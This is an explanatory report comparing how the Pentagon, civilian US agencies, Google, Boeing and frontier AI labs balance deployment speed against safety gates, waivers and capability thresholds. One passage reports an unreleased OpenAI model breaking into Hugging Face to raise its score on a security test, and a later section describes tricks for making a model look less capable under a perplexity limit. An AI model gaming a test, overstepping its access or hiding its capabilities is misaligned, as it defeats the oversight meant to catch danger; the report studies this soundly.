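On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells the department's AI office to create "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" metrics for seven leading projects, without defining either term. One of the projects, GenAI.mil, gives chatbots to the department's three million personnel. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

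According to Hegseth, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment". He probably means how closely AI systems do what their developers intended, though he could mean agreement among officials. He orders metrics for only one of the two risks he compares.

The AI office reports these metrics every month to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Other metrics cover how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission, and the department will mainly use those to decide which projects to fund or drop. Project leaders therefore have a strong reason to get systems into use quickly.

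A mission metric might reveal some safety problems, since a system that keeps misidentifying targets does little to help the mission. But it could easily miss a rare failure in a system that usually works well. Senior officials may still see safety figures, because the AI office could add one to its monthly report without an order from Hegseth, and the strategy's classified annex could require them. The published strategy doesn't require anyone to show them.

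### Who can remove a safeguard

Hegseth also told the under secretary to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. His list of "blockers" includes slow hiring and contracting, as well as testing and "authorizations to operate", the security approvals a computer system needs before people can use it. In a speech covered by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks".

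The board can't waive laws, but much of the Pentagon's AI safety policy isn't law. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traces the Pentagon's AI ethics principles to a 2020 memo by the secretary of defense. The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, took shape in a 2021 memo by the deputy secretary. The board could presumably waive requirements that rest only on memos like these.

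The AI office both promotes AI and oversees Responsible AI. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. One official therefore reads the speed figures, supervises the office that would object to a shortcut, and sets up the board that can approve the shortcut. The Responsible AI Division, a small team inside the AI office, also has a speed goal. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers.

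Giving one person so much authority could help the department remove pointless checks, because that person can see both what a check is for and the delay it causes. But they need information about the danger the check is meant to prevent, as well as about the delay.

### The case for speed and the reply to it

The main argument for speed is that an enemy with better AI could win battles and kill American soldiers, and GAO notes that US adversaries are investing heavily in AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary, as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth says new models are more robust as well as smarter, and he wants the department to deploy them within 30 days of public release. If he is right about robustness, a slow update can itself be a safety problem.

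Delay also wastes staff time. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. This is one official's estimate, and it doesn't cover the draft's accuracy.

Critics object that the strategy turns safeguards into exceptions that officials can negotiate away. Skipping the safeguards might not make the military faster, because soldiers may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust. The Pentagon used to make this argument itself. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming people's hesitancy.

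Whether delay or haste is riskier probably depends on the project. If GenAI.mil gives an analyst a bad summary, the analyst may well catch the mistake. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through the Maven Smart System platform. A mistake in combat could kill someone before anybody noticed it. Ranking projects by speed treats a week saved on office software the same as a week saved on testing a targeting system.

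### What has happened since January

The velocity metrics were due within 30 days of Hegseth's speech. Neither the resulting figures nor the board's waivers appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the projects sped up or which safeguards they lost.

GenAI.mil offers a rough indication. Hegseth promised that Grok, xAI's model, would join the site in January. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived with ChatGPT on August 31. That is seven months late and far outside the 30-day goal for new models. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT after months of security testing. At least one slow check therefore remained in place, although that doesn't explain why Grok was late too.

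More is known about the Pentagon's safety work, and most of it is unfavorable. By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The council that coordinates Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

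GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Four said their offices hadn't identified operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more.

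Most of this happened before the January strategy, and GAO's findings show that oversight was already thin when the velocity metrics were introduced. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth issued the strategy, and GAO finished its survey in August 2025. Officials said that other work had displaced the council's meetings, and some of that work was a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

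An organization can also lose a safeguard through staff cuts, without anyone waiving it. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of weapons. A GAO report from June 2026, summarized in SimIS's *GAO* (2026), found that the remaining staff had more programs than they could handle and lacked expertise in some areas of warfare.

The Pentagon had a compliance metric for Responsible AI, but it was in a different document from the velocity metrics. Its 2022 plan contained 64 tasks, and a later management plan set targets for finishing them. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports targets of 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. In April 2026, 55% of the tasks were finished. To reach 84% by the end of September, the department would have had to finish 19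 tasks in under six months, after finishing 35 in almost four years.

Even finishing 100% of the tasks would have been weak evidence of safety because, according to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the AI office counted finished tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. Missing the target doesn't seem to have brought in more staff, since officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The department has since agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

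### What the civilian inventories record

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to adopt AI faster and to ensure that "rapid AI innovation is not achieved at the expense of the American people".

The extra safety requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. National Law Review describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or other important interests. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them, have humans oversee them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the systems.

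Each agency also publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers each use's stage of development, expected benefits and starting date. For high-impact uses that an agency has fully deployed, it also covers whether the agency tested the system, had it independently reviewed, and set up monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeals process.

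Suppose an agency uses AI to help decide disability claims. Its inventory entry might show that the system went live in June and that staff had tested it. The form has no field for the number of claims the system got wrong in the test or the time from proposal to launch. Someone reading the inventory can therefore count deployments and check compliance, but can't see deployment speed or harm.

Agencies have to answer the risk questions only for systems they have fully deployed, so the inventory comes too late to inform the launch decision, though it may embarrass an agency that skipped its tests. An official making that decision would need an internal report with the same information and preferably the test results.

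### How many uses, and how many are risky

The 2025 federal AI inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half (1,818) were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports lower growth for the same inventory, probably because it uses a higher 2024 total. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, and an increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69%.

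Even the 69% increase overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from broader reporting, including research uses NASA had previously left out, rather than a major change in how much AI it used. Without NASA, the increase from the 2,133 baseline is about 51%. Other agencies may also have reported their uses more thoroughly.

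High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. The number of these uses still rose, from roughly 340 on the larger 2024 count to 430. OMB had also changed the definition, and agencies listed another 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Including them would bring the 2025 share to about 15%, so the new category, rather than a shift towards safer uses, could account for most of the fall in share.

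### Complying, waiving and relabeling

When the April deadline arrived, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had met the requirements, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified AI uses so that the requirements no longer applied.

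Reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact lets an agency improve its compliance figure without making anything safer. If an agency has ten high-impact uses and has completed the safety steps for seven, reclassifying the other three raises its compliance from 70% to 100%. Reclassifying can also be legitimate. NASA initially flagged three uses as potentially high-impact and says a thorough assessment found that they didn't meet the criteria.

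The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies plenty of room to do this. Many told OMB that a use wasn't high-impact because the AI's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that some uses of AI to evaluate job applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

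A label can also become wrong after an agency assigns it. If a caseworker makes each decision and the AI only advises, the AI may not be the principal basis for the decision. If the agency then cuts its staff until caseworkers approve whatever the AI recommends, the AI effectively becomes the principal basis, though the inventory entry may look the same. This worry is realistic, since an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

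Agencies can also waive a safety requirement openly. An agency's chief AI officer has to explain in writing why meeting the requirement for a particular system would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Production pressure could influence waivers on the second ground. But OMB requires agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification, which should make officials more careful than if they could waive requirements privately. It may also encourage relabeling, because a relabeled use needs no waiver.

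Nobody seems to have published a government-wide count of these waivers. Such a count would be more useful alongside the number of relabeled uses, since a low number of waivers could mean either that agencies complied or that they relabeled uses.

### Comparing the two systems

| | Pentagon strategy | Civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed metric | Deployment velocity, cycle time and usage | Number of AI uses and their stage |
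| Safety metric | None ordered in the published strategy | Compliance answers for deployed high-impact uses |
| Main readers | Two senior officials, monthly | OMB and the public, yearly |
| Who can waive safeguards | Barrier Removal Board | Each agency's chief AI officer |
| Public record of waivers | Not required by the strategy | Summary and justification |

The civilian system partly covers the Pentagon. OMB exempts it from the inventory but still requires it to report waivers of OMB's requirements. That duty doesn't cover waivers of the Pentagon's own rules.

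Research on rewards and targets suggests that the Pentagon's system should push people harder towards speed than the civilian one. Pentagon leaders get frequent speed figures, tie funding to usage, and can remove many of the checks that cause delay. The civilian system at least makes it awkward to deploy risky AI without testing it. But neither the Pentagon nor the civilian agencies publish how often AI causes serious harm, so nobody can check whether the Pentagon's projects have become more dangerous than the civilian ones.

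Even with those figures, the comparison would be weak evidence of the effect of reporting. An AI system used in combat would be more dangerous than one that sorts benefit claims, whatever the agencies reported. Hegseth also wanted speed before he chose the metrics, so the metrics may reflect the Pentagon's priorities more than they influence them. Civilian agencies have to complete the safety steps or stop using the system, and that requirement could protect people even if nobody published an inventory. The study of mine-safety disclosure could isolate the effect of reporting much better because it had a comparison group.

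Civilian agencies also moved quickly without velocity metrics. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This suggests that a government can adopt AI quickly without measuring deployment time.

The Pentagon could run a much better test on its own projects. Hegseth told each military department, command and defense agency to choose at least three projects to follow the leading seven. The AI office could pick half of these at random and report their test failures and incidents alongside their velocity, and report only velocity for the rest. It could then compare how many safeguards each group asked the board to waive. Waiver requests are probably common enough to count within a year, while serious accidents are hopefully too rare.

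## Rules that let the safety figure stop the schedule

A manager who reads a bad safety figure in a joint report can still launch. A gate removes that choice by blocking the launch until a set condition is met. Suppose her company requires the customer-service assistant to pass the test for leaking customer data before launch. If that test is among the 6% of checks still missing, she can't launch, however she weighs the 94% completed against the 12 days.

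For this to work, the company has to settle in advance what level the safety figure must reach, over what period to measure it, what stops if it falls short, and who can make exceptions. If the company only asks for "satisfactory" leak tests, the manager and her engineers will argue about that word on launch day. OpenAI's testers had a warning about the sycophantic update, but there was no rule for how to respond to it.

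### Google's error budget

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use a gate called an error budget. The company first decides how reliable a service has to be, say 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget for failures. There are 40,320 minutes in 28 days, so the service can fail for about 40 of them. If each release causes two minutes of failure, the budget allows five releases a week:

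| Releases a week | Failure in 28 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 minutes | 8 minutes to spare |
| 5 | 40 minutes | Just within budget |
| 6 | 48 minutes | Releases freeze |

With six releases a week, the team goes over budget at its 21st release, a little over three weeks in. If the company continuously checks the previous 28 days, the team then has to wait nearly five days for its first release to drop out of the count. In the long run, the team makes 21 releases every four weeks, only one more than it would at a steady five a week.

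To release much more often, the team has to make its releases safer. If it halves the failure time per release, it can make ten releases a week within the same budget. It could do this by sending each release to a few users first. When a company counts failed requests instead of minutes, a faulty release that reaches 1% of users takes up about a hundredth as much of the budget as one that reaches everybody.

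*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for a mobile game. Once the game has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. Thurgood describes the freeze as "permission to focus exclusively on reliability", not as a punishment. That permission could matter a lot under production pressure, because an engineer who wants to spend a week on testing no longer has to argue for it.

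But an error budget also gives a careful team a reason to speed up. Treynor Sloss (2017) writes in *Tenets of SRE* that a team would ideally use its whole budget on taking risks to launch quickly. By this reasoning, the team with four releases a week is wasting the eight minutes it has left over. The rule encourages speed while failures are below the threshold and safety once they exceed it. Whether introducing an error budget makes a company faster or slower overall depends on how many of its teams were already over the threshold.

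Treynor Sloss argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, since users can't tell it from 99.999%. He makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A leak of customer data is probably another exception, and it might not use any of the error budget, since it causes no downtime. A freeze on releases wouldn't stop the leak either. Freezes work for outages because software changes cause roughly 70% of them at Google, but a flawed assistant stays flawed until someone fixes or withdraws it.

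A four-week window is also nearly useless when harm is rare. Suppose a company makes four launches in each window and halts launches after any serious leak. If each launch has a 1% risk of a serious leak, 96% of windows will pass without a halt, and doubling the risk lowers that only to 92%. For rare harm, a company needs a gate based on something it can check before launch, such as the leak test result.

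Thurgood and Treynor Sloss explain how error budgets should work, but they give no figures on how often teams obey the freeze or how much reliability improves.

### Boeing's production cap

In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by limiting production of the Max to 38 aircraft a month so that the company would put safety and quality ahead of speed, AviationPros reported.

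Boeing and the FAA agreed on six indicators of production quality, which they check every month. According to AirInsight, Boeing may build faster only after keeping these in the green zone for a required number of months. This rule is less strict than an error budget, because bad figures block an increase but don't automatically halt production.

For much of its first year, the cap of 38 planes a month probably didn't limit production. Yamat and Funk (2025), in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, report that output fell well below that level in 2024, as Boeing dealt with investigations and a strike that idled its factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap in the second quarter of 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 in October, after inspecting the production lines.

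By May 2026, Boeing had passed the final review for building 47 aircraft a month, after testing its system at that rate. It expected to take a few months to reach that rate consistently. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, plans further increases of five a month, about six months apart. Boeing has more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order, so it has a strong reason to want each increase. Because it can only get one by keeping the quality indicators green, it has a reason to improve quality that a manager who only sees a quality figure next to a production target does not.

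Ortberg has also said that Boeing can't build 57 aircraft a month at its Renton factory with its current safety and quality processes, though it once hoped to. It is opening another production line in Everett instead. Boeing had been working on that line since 2023, before the panel blew off, so the move isn't clear evidence that the company gave up speed to protect quality.

Little public evidence shows whether quality has improved. In Boeing's *737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), Ortberg calls all the indicators "very positive", and the FAA says its inspectors reviewed the lines extensively. Neither statement includes numbers, so outsiders can tell that Boeing satisfied the FAA but not how many faults still leave the factory.

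Any improvement would be hard to credit to the cap because the FAA was also inspecting Boeing closely, seeking $3.1 million in fines and trying to strengthen the company's safety culture. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume final safety inspections of the Max, which the agency had taken over after two crashes killed 346 people. If quality gets worse, investigators will have to work out whether the higher production rate or the change in inspections caused it.

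AirInsight expected the increase to 42 to be a "perfunctory" decision once the indicators had been green for long enough. That makes the gate predictable, which Boeing and its suppliers need for planning. But the gate then depends heavily on the six indicators being the right ones, as BP's reliance on its injury rate showed.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

Companies that build the most advanced AI models write gates into their frontier safety frameworks. They list capabilities that could make a model dangerous and decide what safeguards each one requires, so they don't have to wait for accidents. A company couldn't sensibly set an error budget for the "severe harm" covered by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which means harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

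In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a security test.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The company also made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, so a ten-day run might take 12 days on the same machines.

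On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may still release a model that meets the threshold, but it must use stronger safeguards.

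The threshold only partly explains OpenAI's slowdown in August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Without the breach, the evidence about Astra might have led to a shorter pause or none.

The breach also exposed a weakness in gates based on capability. If safeguards switch on only when a model reaches a certain level of capability, they depend on someone noticing that it has. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

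### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work such as alignment.

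Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. He calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

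The consequence was clear, since training didn't start in November. But outsiders can't tell from a phrase like "a higher standard" what would count as meeting it. Anthropic also named a month for restarting. Under a strict gate, training would begin when the company met the standard, whether that took two weeks or eight months. Anthropic said "at least," so it could still wait longer. A start in January would be reassuring if Anthropic explained what had changed since November.

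Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns at AI companies. He told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a gate that many companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training:

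$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and have usually been more capable. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

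Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. As at Boeing, the schedule would depend on a safety measure. A vague milestone would make the limits easy to lift, so its wording matters as much as the perplexity figure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the general idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay.

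Developers could reach the limits quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would take about four months to reach at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one. These figures come from text in OpenAI's codebase, so they may not apply to other companies.

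Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to write code or solve science problems. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

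Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers this far from certain, and companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

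Gaming the measure could be simple. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. A less obvious trick is to train the model with a perplexity of 4 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. This raises its perplexity to about 4.9, making it look less capable, although it predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before.

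Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Honest changes are harder to judge, because a company might have good reasons to split text into tokens differently or to train for something other than predicting the next token, and either could change the perplexity score.

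Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies will keep discovering better training methods while they wait. When the limit lifts, a company could use all of them at once and make up much of the lost time. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. They still favor Pachocki's proposal without that addition, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the delay gains time and companies can improve a flawed standard later. That seems right to me only if the first limit doesn't become an excuse for avoiding stricter ones. They acknowledge this risk but think the benefits outweigh it.

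### Moved thresholds and exceptions

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and will be most tempted to do so when the threshold is about to stop the schedule. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework in the same month that Astra approached the Critical threshold. This doesn't show that OpenAI was loosening its rules, though the timing looks bad. The first change it announced was the expensive monitoring system, and two weeks later it still classed Astra as Critical.

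Thurgood's policy guards against convenient changes by setting a date, almost a year after approval, for the company to revisit the rules. If the manager's company did the same, she could argue for a looser leak test at the annual review but not on the day her assistant failed it.

A gate also needs exceptions, because a freeze that blocked security fixes would make the service more dangerous. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements about the budget to the chief technology officer, which settles them quickly but gives the decision to an executive who may also want the release. The company could at least count the exceptions and report them next to the safety figure, much as civilian agencies have to publish summaries of their waivers. Ten exceptions in a quarter would suggest that the threshold is wrong or that nobody takes it seriously.

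People have most to gain from bending a measure when they are close to the threshold, which is where Madsen found the most airline accidents. A team that has used 39 of its 40 minutes has a strong reason to decide that the latest two-minute outage didn't affect anyone. Thurgood anticipates miscounting in both directions. The team must work on reliability if miscounted errors hide a missed target, but it may keep developing new features if errors that hurt no users caused the miss.

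Such a rule works better if software counts the failures. Software records failed requests whether or not anyone wants to report them, but a rule that stops the schedule based on reported near misses gives people another reason to keep quiet, as the copper miners did under production pressure.

Some thresholds need people to test for them, and the company decides how many people to employ and whom they answer to. A threshold can therefore stay the same on paper while the company gets worse at detecting when a model has crossed it. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

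### Rivals without a gate

A company that pauses because of its own safety rules may fall behind one that has no such rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

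The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everyone slowed down. If Anthropic has an eight-week lead and waits six weeks while its rivals carry on, it has two weeks left. Waiting makes sense for Anthropic if it thinks an accident would be worse than losing those six weeks, or that its rivals will wait too.

OpenAI tried to deal with the problem in the April 2025 version of its framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

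One reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous capability may protect nobody if it is already freely available. But a second carelessly released system can still add to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. And if every company had a similar clause, one careless release could lead the others to lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly safer than the one before.

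If every company faced the same safety limit, none could use competition as an excuse to pass it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include required risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A shared limit would disadvantage the leading company less than slowing down alone, since its rivals would also have to stop when they reached it.

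Critics doubt that AI companies should lead this effort. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices.

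Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. They could check whether a company has met its own standard, which would make a delay like Anthropic's much easier to trust. But access alone wouldn't let them stop a training run. Boeing, by contrast, had to convince an agency that could both inspect its factories and refuse to let it build more planes.
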